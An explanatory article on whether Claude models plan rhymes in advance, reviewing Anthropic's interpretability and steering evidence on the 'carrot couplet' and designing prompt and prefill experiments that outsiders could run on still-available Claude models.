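# Testing from outside whether Claude plans its rhymes: prompt and prefill experiments

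## What Anthropic reported about rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The program then adds one token to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation. The Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, produce all their text this way, including rhyming verse. Verse is an unusual case because the rhyming word comes at the end of the line, and the words before it have to lead up to it.

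In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. They found internal activity representing particular rhyme words at the end of a couplet's first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they altered that activity, the second line changed. All of this evidence comes from inside the model, which only Anthropic can examine. Everyone else has only prompts and replies and, on some models, prefill, which means writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue. How much of the claim they can test this way depends on exactly what the team found.

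Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a model could finish a rhyming line. In pure improvisation, it writes the start of the line without regard to the rhyme, then picks a last word that both rhymes and fits. In planning, the model represents a word for the ending before it begins the line, then writes the line to lead to that word. Planning in this sense refers to the timing of steps in a computation and does not require the model to intend or be aware of anything.

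A model that writes one token at a time could still either plan its rhymes or improvise them. At each step it can draw on activity it computed at every earlier token, so something worked out at the end of line one is still available when it writes the last word of line two. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account, says the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected to see two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the final word. This makes it less likely that they found planning because they were hoping to. A separate concern is that most of the detailed evidence is about a single poem.

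### How the team looked inside

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model, is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its attention layers carry information from one token's position to another, and between them are layers of artificial neurons that process information at a single position. A typical neuron is hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers trained a substitute for the neuron layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It does approximately the same job using units called features, which more often have one recognisable meaning. The transcoder has 30 million features, only a small share of which are active at any moment. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so one that responds to mentions of rabbits is labelled "rabbit".

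An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to a particular output word. The team starts from the word, works back through the features that raised its probability, drops those that contributed little, and groups the rest by hand. Strictly, the graph describes the substitute model, not Claude, and part of Claude's activity ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. The team also copies Claude's attention pattern and holds it fixed, so a graph cannot show why attention went where it did. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses.

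The team tests a hypothesis by steering the original model. They suppress a feature by forcing its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value while the model runs, and inject one by adding activity that was not there. They settled their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of steering. They give most weight to changes in the output text, because some of the changes that steering produces in other features follow automatically from how the intervention works and so don't help confirm the hypothesis.

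### The carrot couplet, step by step

The prompt was the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when the most likely token was chosen at every step.

The team built an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". Read forwards, it starts at "it", the last word of the first line, where features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et" are active. These feed features for the whole words "rabbit" and "habit" at the next token, the newline that ends the first line. The word features feed others at "starving", the last token before the final word, and those raise the probability of "rabbit". The full graph also contains features for smaller pieces of sound, such as the "ab" in "grab".

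The "rabbit" and "habit" features are surprising because they are active at the newline, whereas pure improvisation would have brought rhyme and meaning together only at "starving". Carrots suggest rabbits anyway, so the "rabbit" feature alone would prove little. The "habit" feature is stronger evidence that the model is already considering rhyme, because "habit" has nothing to do with carrots and shares only its sound with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues add that these seem to be the ordinary features for the two words, the same ones that respond when the model reads about rabbits or habits. They found no special mechanism for words that are still to come.

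A second graph, built backwards from the word "like", shows that the early "rabbit" activity affects more than the ending. The "rabbit" features at the newline promote a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and these make "like" more probable. Anthropic calls this backward planning, meaning that the ending affects the words that lead up to it. In forward planning, the simpler part of the claim, an early representation of the ending causes the later word.

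### What steering did to the line

The team then steered the model at the newline and measured the outcome in two ways. In one set of tests, they gave the model the second line through "starving" and had it finish the line. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line, and the team estimated how often each final word occurred from 500 samples per condition. The table gives the most frequent endings that Lindsey and colleagues report.

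| Steering at the newline | Line already written up to "starving" | Whole second line written afresh |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
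| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The middle column fits the planning explanation well. Suppressing "rabbit" makes the model write "habit" instead. Suppressing the rhyme sound still produces an animal that could be starving, but one that no longer rhymes. Substituting a different sound changes the animal to a chimpanzee. In a related test, the model had only "His hunger was" to continue from. With "rabbit" suppressed, it continued with "a powerful habit", dropping both the animal and the comparison leading to it. This is the most direct evidence for backward planning on this poem, because removing an ending changed the middle of the line.

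The right-hand column, where the model wrote the whole line freely, is messier, and it matters to anyone who wants to work from text alone. The famous "rabbit" ending was not the typical one. It appeared in 22% of the samples, while "habit" and "it" appeared in 34% each. Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated it, but "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, and "it" gained instead. The drop in "habit" is more than chance would usually produce with 500 samples on each side. So the popular version of the result, in which the runner-up replaces the suppressed favourite, holds when the opening of the line is fixed but not when it is free.

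The study also leaves open whether the model plans the lines that end in "it", which make up about a third of the unsteered lines. One published sample ends "he was gonna stab it", where "stab" rhymes with "grab" and the final word merely repeats. The published diagrams show candidate features for "rabbit" and "habit" but none for "stab". The model may plan these lines through features that the team did not display or the transcoder did not capture, or it may improvise them.

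Injecting "green" gives a cleaner result. When "starving" was already written, the model reached "green" awkwardly, often by adding another noun first ("gremlin green"), and the three most common versions together made up about 41% of completions. When the model wrote the whole line, 73% of samples ended in "green", including natural phrases such as "freeing it from the garden's green". The injection was also weaker in this condition. If the model composes towards an ending, a weaker injection should be able to succeed more often when the model has room to prepare, as it did here. The line no longer rhymes, since "green" does not go with "grab it", so an injected ending can evidently override the rhyme requirement as well as satisfy it.

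### Where the steering works

Every intervention so far was at the newline, the position indicated by the graph. To test whether the position matters, the team ran a sweep in which they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token of the prompt at a time, recording the probability of "green" as the final word. Only the intervention at the newline had any effect.

This result is hard to reconcile with improvisation. If the injected activity just made the word "green" more likely wherever it was present, it should have worked best right before the final word, where it did nothing. The injection is the informative half of the procedure because the team could apply it equally well at every position. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so suppressing them anywhere else removed nothing. The sweep covers only this one poem.

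Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the silver moon and its gentle light, the model originally wrote about the peaceful night. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about lighting the path of a lone white rabbit.

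The study does not define a "case". Seventy per cent of 25 is 17.5, so the figure cannot be an exact count from one attempt per poem. Two words in each of 25 poems would give 35 successes in 50 attempts, but there could also have been several samples per poem. If it was 35 out of 50, sampling error puts the underlying rate anywhere between about 56% and 81%. It is also unclear how strictly successes were scored, because one example presented as a success, from the "rabbit" condition, ends "like a timid hare". Either the examples were held to a looser standard than the count, or the count included near misses.

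Even a firm 70% would show only that activity at that point in the text can determine how a line ends, in a variety of poems and not just the one about the carrot. Neither word came from the poems being tested, so the result does not measure how often the model determines its endings this way when nobody intervenes.

### The limits the team gives, and one it does not

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They give two possible explanations: the transcoder may have no features for some of the planned words, or the model may not always plan. If the transcoder is missing features, the model may plan nearly every rhyme, and a test from outside could find signs of planning in most poems. If the model plans only some of its rhymes, even a perfect test on text would find nothing in the rest, and the average over many poems would be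 a middling value that is easy to misread.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. They call these cases "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but may not in others. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), who later looked for planning in other models with simpler methods, describe the Claude result as a "qualitative study". That description seems fair for the carrot couplet but less so for the 25 poems.

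The study includes too little detail about steering strength. Jacopin (2026), who stress-tests the rhyme result on small open models in *Planning or Improvisation?*, objects that the original documents no numerical strength. This is right for the position sweep and the 25 poems, but the diagrams for the other tests do print multipliers. The team mostly suppressed features at minus ten times their normal maximum. For "green", they suppressed at minus fifteen and injected at plus fifteen when the line was already written up to "starving", and used minus ten and plus five when the model was free to write the whole line.

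These steering strengths are large. In an antonym experiment in the same study, Lindsey and colleagues describe even a sixfold injection as being of "unnatural strength". Ordinary text would never push a feature to minus ten times its usual maximum, so some of the resulting behavior may be a reaction to the push itself. The lines remain mostly grammatical and their endings change in the predicted direction, which counts against the idea that steering merely disrupted the model. Without knowing the strength used in the position sweep, we can't tell whether steering at the other positions has no effect or would have worked at a higher strength.

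### The same couplet in a newer model

Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet in May 2026 with a different tool and a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two copies of a model trained together. One copy turns the internal activity at a single token into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training brings the rebuilt activity closer to the original. Researchers can read the descriptions directly, without labeling features.

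At the newline after "grab it", the description for Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentions a rabbit and includes possible endings such as "a greedy rabbit". It also contains false details, including a quotation about wearing a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know that their tool's descriptions include made-up details and advise reading for recurring themes.

To steer the model, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They reconstructed the activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's activations at the newline only. With strong enough steering, lines no longer ended in "rabbit" and instead ended in "mouse" or "house" about equally often. One steered line reads "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". They reported that steering worked about half the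 time and that some outputs broke down, including one that stopped to explain in brackets that the humour was intentional.

A stricter version of the test replaces the model's own activity at the newline with the rebuilt activity. This changed nothing on Opus 4.6, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. The evidence for planning in Haiku therefore now includes a second method that does not rely on the transcoder, while the evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activity may not be accurate enough. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), omits these caveats and states that Opus 4.6 plans ahead of time to end its rhyme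 with "rabbit".

The choice of poem is also a problem. Without steering, Opus 4.6 wrote, word for word, the line that Lindsey and colleagues had published in March 2025. That couplet could well have been in its training data, and a model recalling a memorized line would also represent "rabbit" before the line starts. Steering would therefore give much the same result whether the model planned the line or recalled it. A new couplet would have avoided this problem.

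### Why nobody outside can repeat it

Steering a model requires its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it computes, and Anthropic does not publish them for any Claude model. Finding the features requires the 30-million-feature transcoder, which is also private, and training a replacement would require access to the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues published their attribution graphs in interactive form, so readers can follow the links from "it" to the newline to "rabbit", but cannot compute a graph for a new poem. In 2026 Anthropic released code for its newer method and trained versions for several open models (models with public weights), but none for Claude.

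As Jacopin points out, this means no one outside the company has checked the position sweep from end to end. Researchers have looked for similar planning in open models instead, with mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, reports little of it when the Qwen-3 models complete couplets. Such work can show whether the mechanism is common, but not whether Claude has it.

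An outsider could run only the first condition in the table of endings, in which the model writes its second line without steering. This takes a prompt and a few hundred samples. Beyond that, an outsider can change only the words the model reads.

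## What the claim predicts about the text a model writes

Changing the words a model reads can show whether it plans its rhymes only if planning and improvising would lead it to write different words. They would for part of Anthropic's claim, but no amount of text could test the rest. The claim has four parts: the model uses the rhyme sound early, it represents a specific word early, it does so at the newline, and it composes the line towards that word.

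### Which parts a text could contradict

The first line sets the rhyme sound. If the model uses that sound early, the opening words of the second line should depend on it. A first line ending in "grab it" should lead to different openings than a line with nearly the same meaning that ends in "glee". If both lines lead to the same openings at the same rates, the sound did not influence them, which counts against this part of the claim. A weaker claim could still be true, that the model registered the sound but did not use it until the last word.

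An early representation of a specific word is harder to detect from the text. The model could carry forward only the requirement to end on a sound like "-abbit" and choose between "rabbit" and "habit" at the final position. Openings that suit one of the two words, such as a comparison that needs an animal, are some evidence that the model had represented the word and not just the sound. Their absence proves little, because "rabbit" could be active from the newline onwards and affect only the last word, and the line would then read exactly like an improvised one.

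The text a model writes can't show whether it plans the rhyme at the newline. The model could do the same work one token earlier, at "it", or it could look back at the first line and work out possible endings afresh before every word of the second. All three arrangements can produce the same probability distribution over possible lines. Replacing the line break with a slash would not show which one the model uses, since it might do at the slash what it had done at the newline.

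The part of the claim that directly concerns text is that the model composes the line towards its ending. The planned word is supposed to affect the words before it, and anyone can count those words in the text.

### How researchers define planning

Researchers looking for planning in open models have defined different criteria for what counts as finding it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for planning. For forward planning, an internal representation of a word must cause the model to output that word more than one token later. For backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to write a context in which the word fits. They reject the looser standard of earlier work, which counted a model as planning if researchers could read a future word from its internal activity. A model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6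 and so on would meet that standard without planning.

Their example of the gap between the two conditions is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That satisfies the forward condition. The only word in between is "is", which the model would write whatever the capital was called, so the backward condition fails. A rhyme could work the same way, with "rabbit" active at the newline but affecting nothing before the end of the line.

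Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, make the same division, but the goal they look for is a rhyme family, a set of words that all rhyme with one another, whereas Hanna and Ameisen look for a specific word or concept. Under the rhyme-family definition, a model that carries forward only "-ight" is planning. Maar and colleagues also separate implicit plans, held in internal activity, from explicit ones that the model writes out. They call planning successful only if the words leading up to the goal make it more likely, which anyone can check from the text. In their regeneration test, they remove the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model supply a last word. If the model restores the original rhyme family more often than chance, the rest of the line was already leading to that family. A shared topic could also produce this result, because first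 lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject will lean towards "light" even if the model paid no attention to sound.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning in terms of individual features. A feature has "future-token encoding" if a later word is among the top few outputs it promotes. It has "precursor influence" if suppressing it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one more word before the later word, and removes the later word. A feature counts as planning only if it has both. A feature that encodes the word but matters only immediately before the word appears counts as improvisation. When the target word is already in the prompt, or when suppression turns the output into nonsense, they record "can't say".

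The carrot couplet meets the second of these criteria, since suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. But precursor influence requires only that the words before the ending change, not that they suit it. A crude intervention that produces an unrelated line could qualify, as long as the line is readable. Hanna and Ameisen's condition and Maar and colleagues' notion of success are stricter on this point, and closer to the ordinary meaning of "composing towards a word".

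Jacopin divides the steering result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and a representation of the planned word is present there. The first claim is compatible with improvisation, because an intervention right before the last word would also work at only one position, by directly affecting the output. The result is evidence of planning only if the other two claims also hold. None of the three is about the words in the middle of the line, so all three could be true of a model that writes the same text as an improviser.

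Backward planning is therefore the only condition in any of these definitions that has to show up in the text. An outsider cannot detect it by collecting many lines and checking whether the early words go with the endings.

### Two writers with the same output

Imagine two writers finishing the carrot couplet, with invented probabilities. The planner chooses the last word first, picking "rabbit" 70% of the time and "habit" otherwise, and then writes the middle of the line to fit. The planner includes the word "like" 90% of the time before "rabbit" and 10% of the time before "habit". The improviser first decides whether to include "like", with no ending in mind, and does so 66% of the time. The improviser then chooses the last word, writing "rabbit" 95.5% of the time after "like" and 20.6% of the time otherwise.

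| Line | Planner | Improviser | Lines per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| with "like", ends in "rabbit" | 0.70 × 0.9 | 0.66 × 0.955 | 630 |
| without "like", ends in "rabbit" | 0.70 × 0.1 | 0.34 × 0.206 | 70 |
| with "like", ends in "habit" | 0.30 × 0.1 | 0.66 × 0.045 | 30 |
| without "like", ends in "habit" | 0.30 × 0.9 | 0.34 × 0.794 | 270 |

The two writers produce the same lines at the same rates. This would be true with other numbers too, because the probability of an opening together with an ending equals both P(ending) × P(opening given ending) and P(opening) × P(ending given opening). So for any writer that plans, there is an improviser that produces the same text at the same rates. In both writers' output, lines with "like" nearly always end in "rabbit". Choosing "like" to prepare for "rabbit" would explain this equally well as choosing "rabbit" to fit "like", and we couldn't tell which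 happened even from a million samples.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) studies a parallel case, a game in which a host picks a secret five-digit number and scores a player's guesses. It compares a host who actually picks a number with one who never does, but answers each guess as if the secret were a number drawn at random from those still compatible with the earlier answers. The two games have exactly the same distribution of outcomes. In 300 simulated games with each host, the player needed 5.92 guesses on average against both.

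An experimenter could tell a human planner from a human improviser by writing "like" into the line. The improviser would then end the line in "rabbit" 95.5% of the time. The planner has already chosen an ending and, if that choice stands, would still end in "rabbit" only 70% of the time. Prefill can insert the word into Claude's line in the same way, but a transformer cannot be this kind of planner.

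### No secret choice at the newline

Unlike the planner in the example, a transformer has nowhere to keep a random choice private while it writes. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens so far fix the model's internal state and its scores for the next token, so randomness enters only when the program picks a token, and it affects later steps only through that token. The activity kept from earlier tokens can't hold such a choice either because, as Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, it is computed from the tokens and contains nothing beyond them.

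Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model's replies before the final question involve no randomness, its state at that point is identical in every run. If the user then asks for the number with random sampling switched on, the answers can differ between runs, but the runs cannot have stored different numbers beforehand because their states were identical. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot both keep a secret undetermined by that conversation and guarantee answers that fit one fixed secret.

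The same reasoning applies to the 500 unsteered lines that Lindsey and colleagues sampled for the carrot couplet. All of them had the same prompt and so started from the same activity at the newline, yet their endings varied. So the newline activity cannot have contained a final decision for any one ending. It can contain several candidates with different weights, as the "rabbit" and "habit" features, active at the same time, also suggest.

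In the invented example, a transformer that plans would give "rabbit" a weight of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3 at the newline. It would then compute the probability of "like" by averaging over the two endings: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If "like" is sampled, the weights become 0.955 and 0.045. An improvising model would produce the same probabilities at every step, but it would compute the 0.66 without using the possible endings. For a model of this kind, planning a rhyme can only mean using the possible endings to compute the next word, and saying that Claude "chooses" rabbit before it starts the line is misleading if it suggests a choice that the model makes in one run but not the next.

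The weights on the candidates can still be very uneven. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and sampled fifty replies to each. A model trained for conversation returned to the same topic far more consistently than it had before that training. When nearly all the weight is on one candidate, the model is committed in practice without needing a private draw.

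A model's planned ending could differ from run to run in two ways. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and such a model could write "rabbit" there and then keep to it. That would be an explicit plan in Maar and colleagues' sense, so any test of the claim about Claude has to run with such reasoning switched off. The other way is to put a random string in the prompt. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) reports varied output from models that receive an arbitrary string at the start of the input, even when they always take the most likely token. One explanation it offers is that a string fixed at the outset may help the model coordinate several choices in advance. A rhyming model could use such a string to pick its ending, but then the choice would depend on something the experimenter can see and hold constant.

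### Why a prefilled opening equals a sampled one

If the tokens so far determine the model's state, it makes no difference who supplied them. Suppose Claude writes "His hunger was like" in one run, and an experimenter prefills the same four words in another. If the rest of the prompt and the tokens are identical, the model would be in the same state in both runs and would give each possible next word the same probability in both. The tokens can differ even when the words match, because a stray space at the end of a prefill can change how the text is split.

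Prefill is therefore less powerful here than it looked for the two writers, because a transformer has no hidden decision for a forced "like" to override. In the example, both the planning model and the improvising model would write "rabbit" 95.5% of the time after a forced "like". Experimenters can still use prefill to measure how the ending depends on the words before it, including after openings the model would very rarely write on its own.

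However, a rare opening can make the model behave unusually. When G. and Lindsey prefilled answers with a topic other than the one the model was heading for, for example by starting the reply to the food question with "Haggis is", the model became less certain of its words for the rest of the answer. They trace such effects partly to an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was, and they conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not its natural behaviour. This doesn't contradict the equivalence, because the model would react the same way if it had drawn the unlikely words itself. But it seldom draws them, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it usually writes.

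Claude models can also notice text they didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual answer to simple preference questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 said the inserted text was not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the text's position, and it never disowned text it had written. Often it returned to its usual answer without mentioning the insertion. The style of the inserted text had the most effect on whether models noticed it, while whether they returned to their usual answer depended mostly on how the text conflicted with their preferences. A poem gives a model less to disagree with, but the safest openings to prefill are still ones it sometimes writes unprompted.

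### What text can still refute

Sampling and forced openings can't distinguish a planning model from an improvising one because both methods keep the first line the same. Changing the required rhyme sound can distinguish them. Suppose a new first line means the same as the old one but needs a rhyme in "ee", and the candidates are now "flea" at 20% and "plea" at 80%. Only "flea" calls for a comparison. A planning model with the same habits as before now writes "like" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The rhyme doesn't yet affect an improvising model at that point, so it still writes "like" 66% of the time. Fifty lines from each model would usually be enough to show this difference.

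If changing only the required sound leaves the words before the rhyme unchanged, backward planning is refuted for those poems. Studies of a model's internals usually can't support so strong a conclusion. Jacopin failed to find a plan at the newline in small open models, but he calls the claims about it "not recovered" rather than refuted, because a plan could exist in a form that his methods could not detect. Backward planning is by definition an effect on the text, so if the text shows no effect, there is no backward planning for better methods to detect.

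The verdict holds only for differences large enough to detect with the number of samples used. It could also be wrong if two endings happen to call for the same preparation. "Rabbit" and "flea" both suit a comparison, so swapping one for the other might leave the line unchanged even though the model prepared for each. Trying several sounds makes that coincidence less likely. The verdict also wouldn't rule out forward planning, since the model might have the word ready and use it only at the end, as in the Austin example. Hanna and Ameisen report roughly this pattern for couplets in the Qwen-3 models.

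If the early words change in ways that make the new rhyme easier to reach, the model prepared the line for its ending. That would contradict the improvisation account that Anthropic's researchers started from. It would not show where in the model the preparation happened, or whether the model was preparing for one word, several, or only a sound.

It also would not show that the model computed anything specially for the future. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways in which early activity can help with later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for later use even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones. A "rabbit" feature at the newline could be a breadcrumb if it is active because the next few words concern a hungry creature. *Understanding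 the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) favours breadcrumbs for the open model Gemma 2, where the features that contribute most to predicting words up to five tokens ahead tend not to be the pre-cached ones. Either process could produce the same couplet, and the same change in the couplet when the rhyme sound changes.

| Part of the claim | Text it predicts | Rival explanation of the same text |
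|---|---|---|
| The model uses the rhyme sound early | The opening of the second line changes when only the required sound changes | The new first line differs slightly in meaning as well as sound, or the model echoes the sound inside the line without regard to the ending |
| It represents a specific word early | The opening suits one word in the rhyme family better than the others | The model carries forward only the sound, and the topic favours an opening that happens to suit that word; or it is recalling a couplet from its training data |
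| It does so at the newline | Nothing distinctive | The model does the same work at the last word of the first line, or afresh at each word of the second |
| It composes the line towards that word | The early words change with the required rhyme and make it easier to reach, even for a reader who cannot see the first line | Both lines share a topic whose common words happen to rhyme, or the model has learned stock phrases that go with certain sounds |

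## Choosing a model, a set of poems and a scoring rule

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model the claim is about, apparently can no longer even be prompted. Anthropic retired it from its API, the interface through which programs query its models, on 19 February 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. Cloud companies that resell Claude set their own retirement dates, which have also passed. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 5 July 2026. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, was due to drop the model on 19 June, according to Soracom's customer notice *End of Support for Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google Gemini 2.5 Flash*.

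Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models' weights and hopes to make them publicly available again. It already lets researchers apply for continued access to another retired model, Claude Opus 4.1, through its External Researcher Access Program. It would be easy to ask whether the programme could also cover 3.5 Haiku. Without that access, the tests have to run on a different Claude model.

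### Claude models that still accept prefill

The prefill experiments need an older model, because Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefill. This applies on Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of software for AI agents. Four older models are still available in December 2026.

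| Model | Who still serves it | Announced end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic, Bedrock, Google Cloud | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic; Google Cloud, marked as deprecated | 22 January 2027 at Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bedrock, for existing customers; Google Cloud, marked as deprecated | 8 April 2027 on Bedrock |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bedrock, for existing customers; Anthropic, for approved researchers | 8 January 2027 on Bedrock |

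Haiku 4.5 is the natural choice, because Anthropic recommends it as the replacement for 3.5 Haiku and both are small, fast models. Anthropic promised to keep it until at least 15 October 2026, but that date has passed, so the company could now retire it with 60 days' notice. Bedrock is safer for a longer study, because a model there spends at least six months in a "legacy" state before AWS removes it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says that new customers cannot use a legacy model and that existing ones may lose access after 15 days without using it. An experimenter should therefore start using Haiku 4.5 on Bedrock before it becomes a legacy model.

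For a couplet, the prefill can contain the heading and the whole first line, so that the model continues the poem, much as in the prompt that Lindsey and colleagues used. The model should write the line break itself, so that the prefill doesn't end in white space.

For models that reject prefill, a common workaround is to put the opening words in the user's message and ask the model to continue from exactly there. A Databricks employee suggests this in reply to cormierjohn's *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, but calls it imperfect. It is a poor substitute for prefill in these tests, because the model reads different tokens than it would after writing the opening itself.

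### Sampling, probabilities and written reasoning

Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At 1, Claude's default, it draws each token with the probability the model gave it. At 0, it always takes the most likely token. Counts of sampled lines estimate the model's probabilities only at 1, so the main experiments should keep the default.

Anthropic is removing the temperature setting. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and the API version dated 21 October 2026 drops the setting for every model, along with the related settings top_p and top_k. Haiku 4.5 accepts either temperature or top_p, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for that model. Getting Haiku 4.5's single most likely line, the kind of output that made the carrot couplet famous, requires an older version of the API.

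Some companies' APIs return the probability of each token along with the text. With such an API, a single request would give the probability of "rabbit" after "starving". Anthropic's API has historically returned only text, so the designs in this reference estimate every probability by counting samples.

Written reasoning is a bigger problem, because a model can plan its rhyme there in plain words. Haiku 4.5 answers without such reasoning unless the user turns it on, and 3.5 Haiku had no reasoning mode at all, as Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* notes. Newer models are less convenient:

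- Claude Opus 5 reasons by default. Users can switch this off only at the "high" effort level or below, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reasons by default, and it returns an error for the setting that used to disable reasoning, as Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* explains.
- Claude Fable 5.1 has reasoning permanently on. Its text also carries a watermark, and watermarks often work by nudging the choice of words, which is the last thing an experimenter wants when counting them.

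An experimenter can't read the reasoning to check for a plan either. The API returns it encrypted, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes, and the readable version available for Opus 5 is a summary, which might leave out a rhyme word.

Software between the experimenter and the model can cause errors that are hard to notice. OpenRouter, a reseller, ignores temperature settings on Opus 4.7 and returns no error. If the model would reject a prefill, Agno's software adds a user message after it, so the request succeeds but is no longer a prefill test. Experimenters can quickly check that a prefill works by ending it mid-word, as in "His hun", and seeing whether the reply begins with "ger".

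### What a result on a successor would mean

A test on Haiku 4.5 can neither confirm nor refute Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 finding about 3.5 Haiku. If the early words of Haiku 4.5's lines don't change with the rhyme sound, that counts against the broader claim that Claude models plan their rhymes. If they do change, it is more plausible that 3.5 Haiku's would have changed too, since the same company built both models for similar purposes. That inference is weak, because Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that even models of different sizes within one open family can differ in which token's activity controls the rhyme.

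Opus 4.6 also belongs in the study because it is the only newer Claude model for which Anthropic has published internal evidence about a couplet, though that evidence is weaker than the evidence for 3.5 Haiku. It doesn't support prefill, but an experiment that changes only the first line doesn't need it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the model until at least 5 February 2027.

### Writing the first lines

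Three published sets of couplets show how to build a new one, and what can go wrong. For the first, Maar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families such as "-ight", "-ake" and "-oat". They checked the 85 lines per family that they used to compute steering directions, and replaced those that ended in the wrong sound. In some families, far too many lines ended in the same word. The researchers redid those families by having a newer Claude model list 17 words for each, checking the list, and having the model write five lines per word. A planning test also needs varied ending words, because first lines that end in the same word tend to share a topic.

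*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses 985 first lines of couplets, written by the open model Qwen3-32B on 43 topics such as first love. Hanna and Ameisen used generated lines to avoid couplets that the models had memorised, and filtered the lines by hand. Their prompts begin with a command that switches off Qwen's written reasoning. Ma and Rui prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 1,200 couplets with varied subjects and rhymes. They then removed the second lines, and they warn that the set may still have biases that are hard to detect.

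Claude models wrote two of the three sets, so those sets are poorly suited to testing Claude. A first line written by one Claude model may suggest an ending that other Claude models also tend to produce. The model being tested could then produce that ending repeatedly, which would look like commitment to a plan. People should write the new lines, or edit lines written by another company's model.

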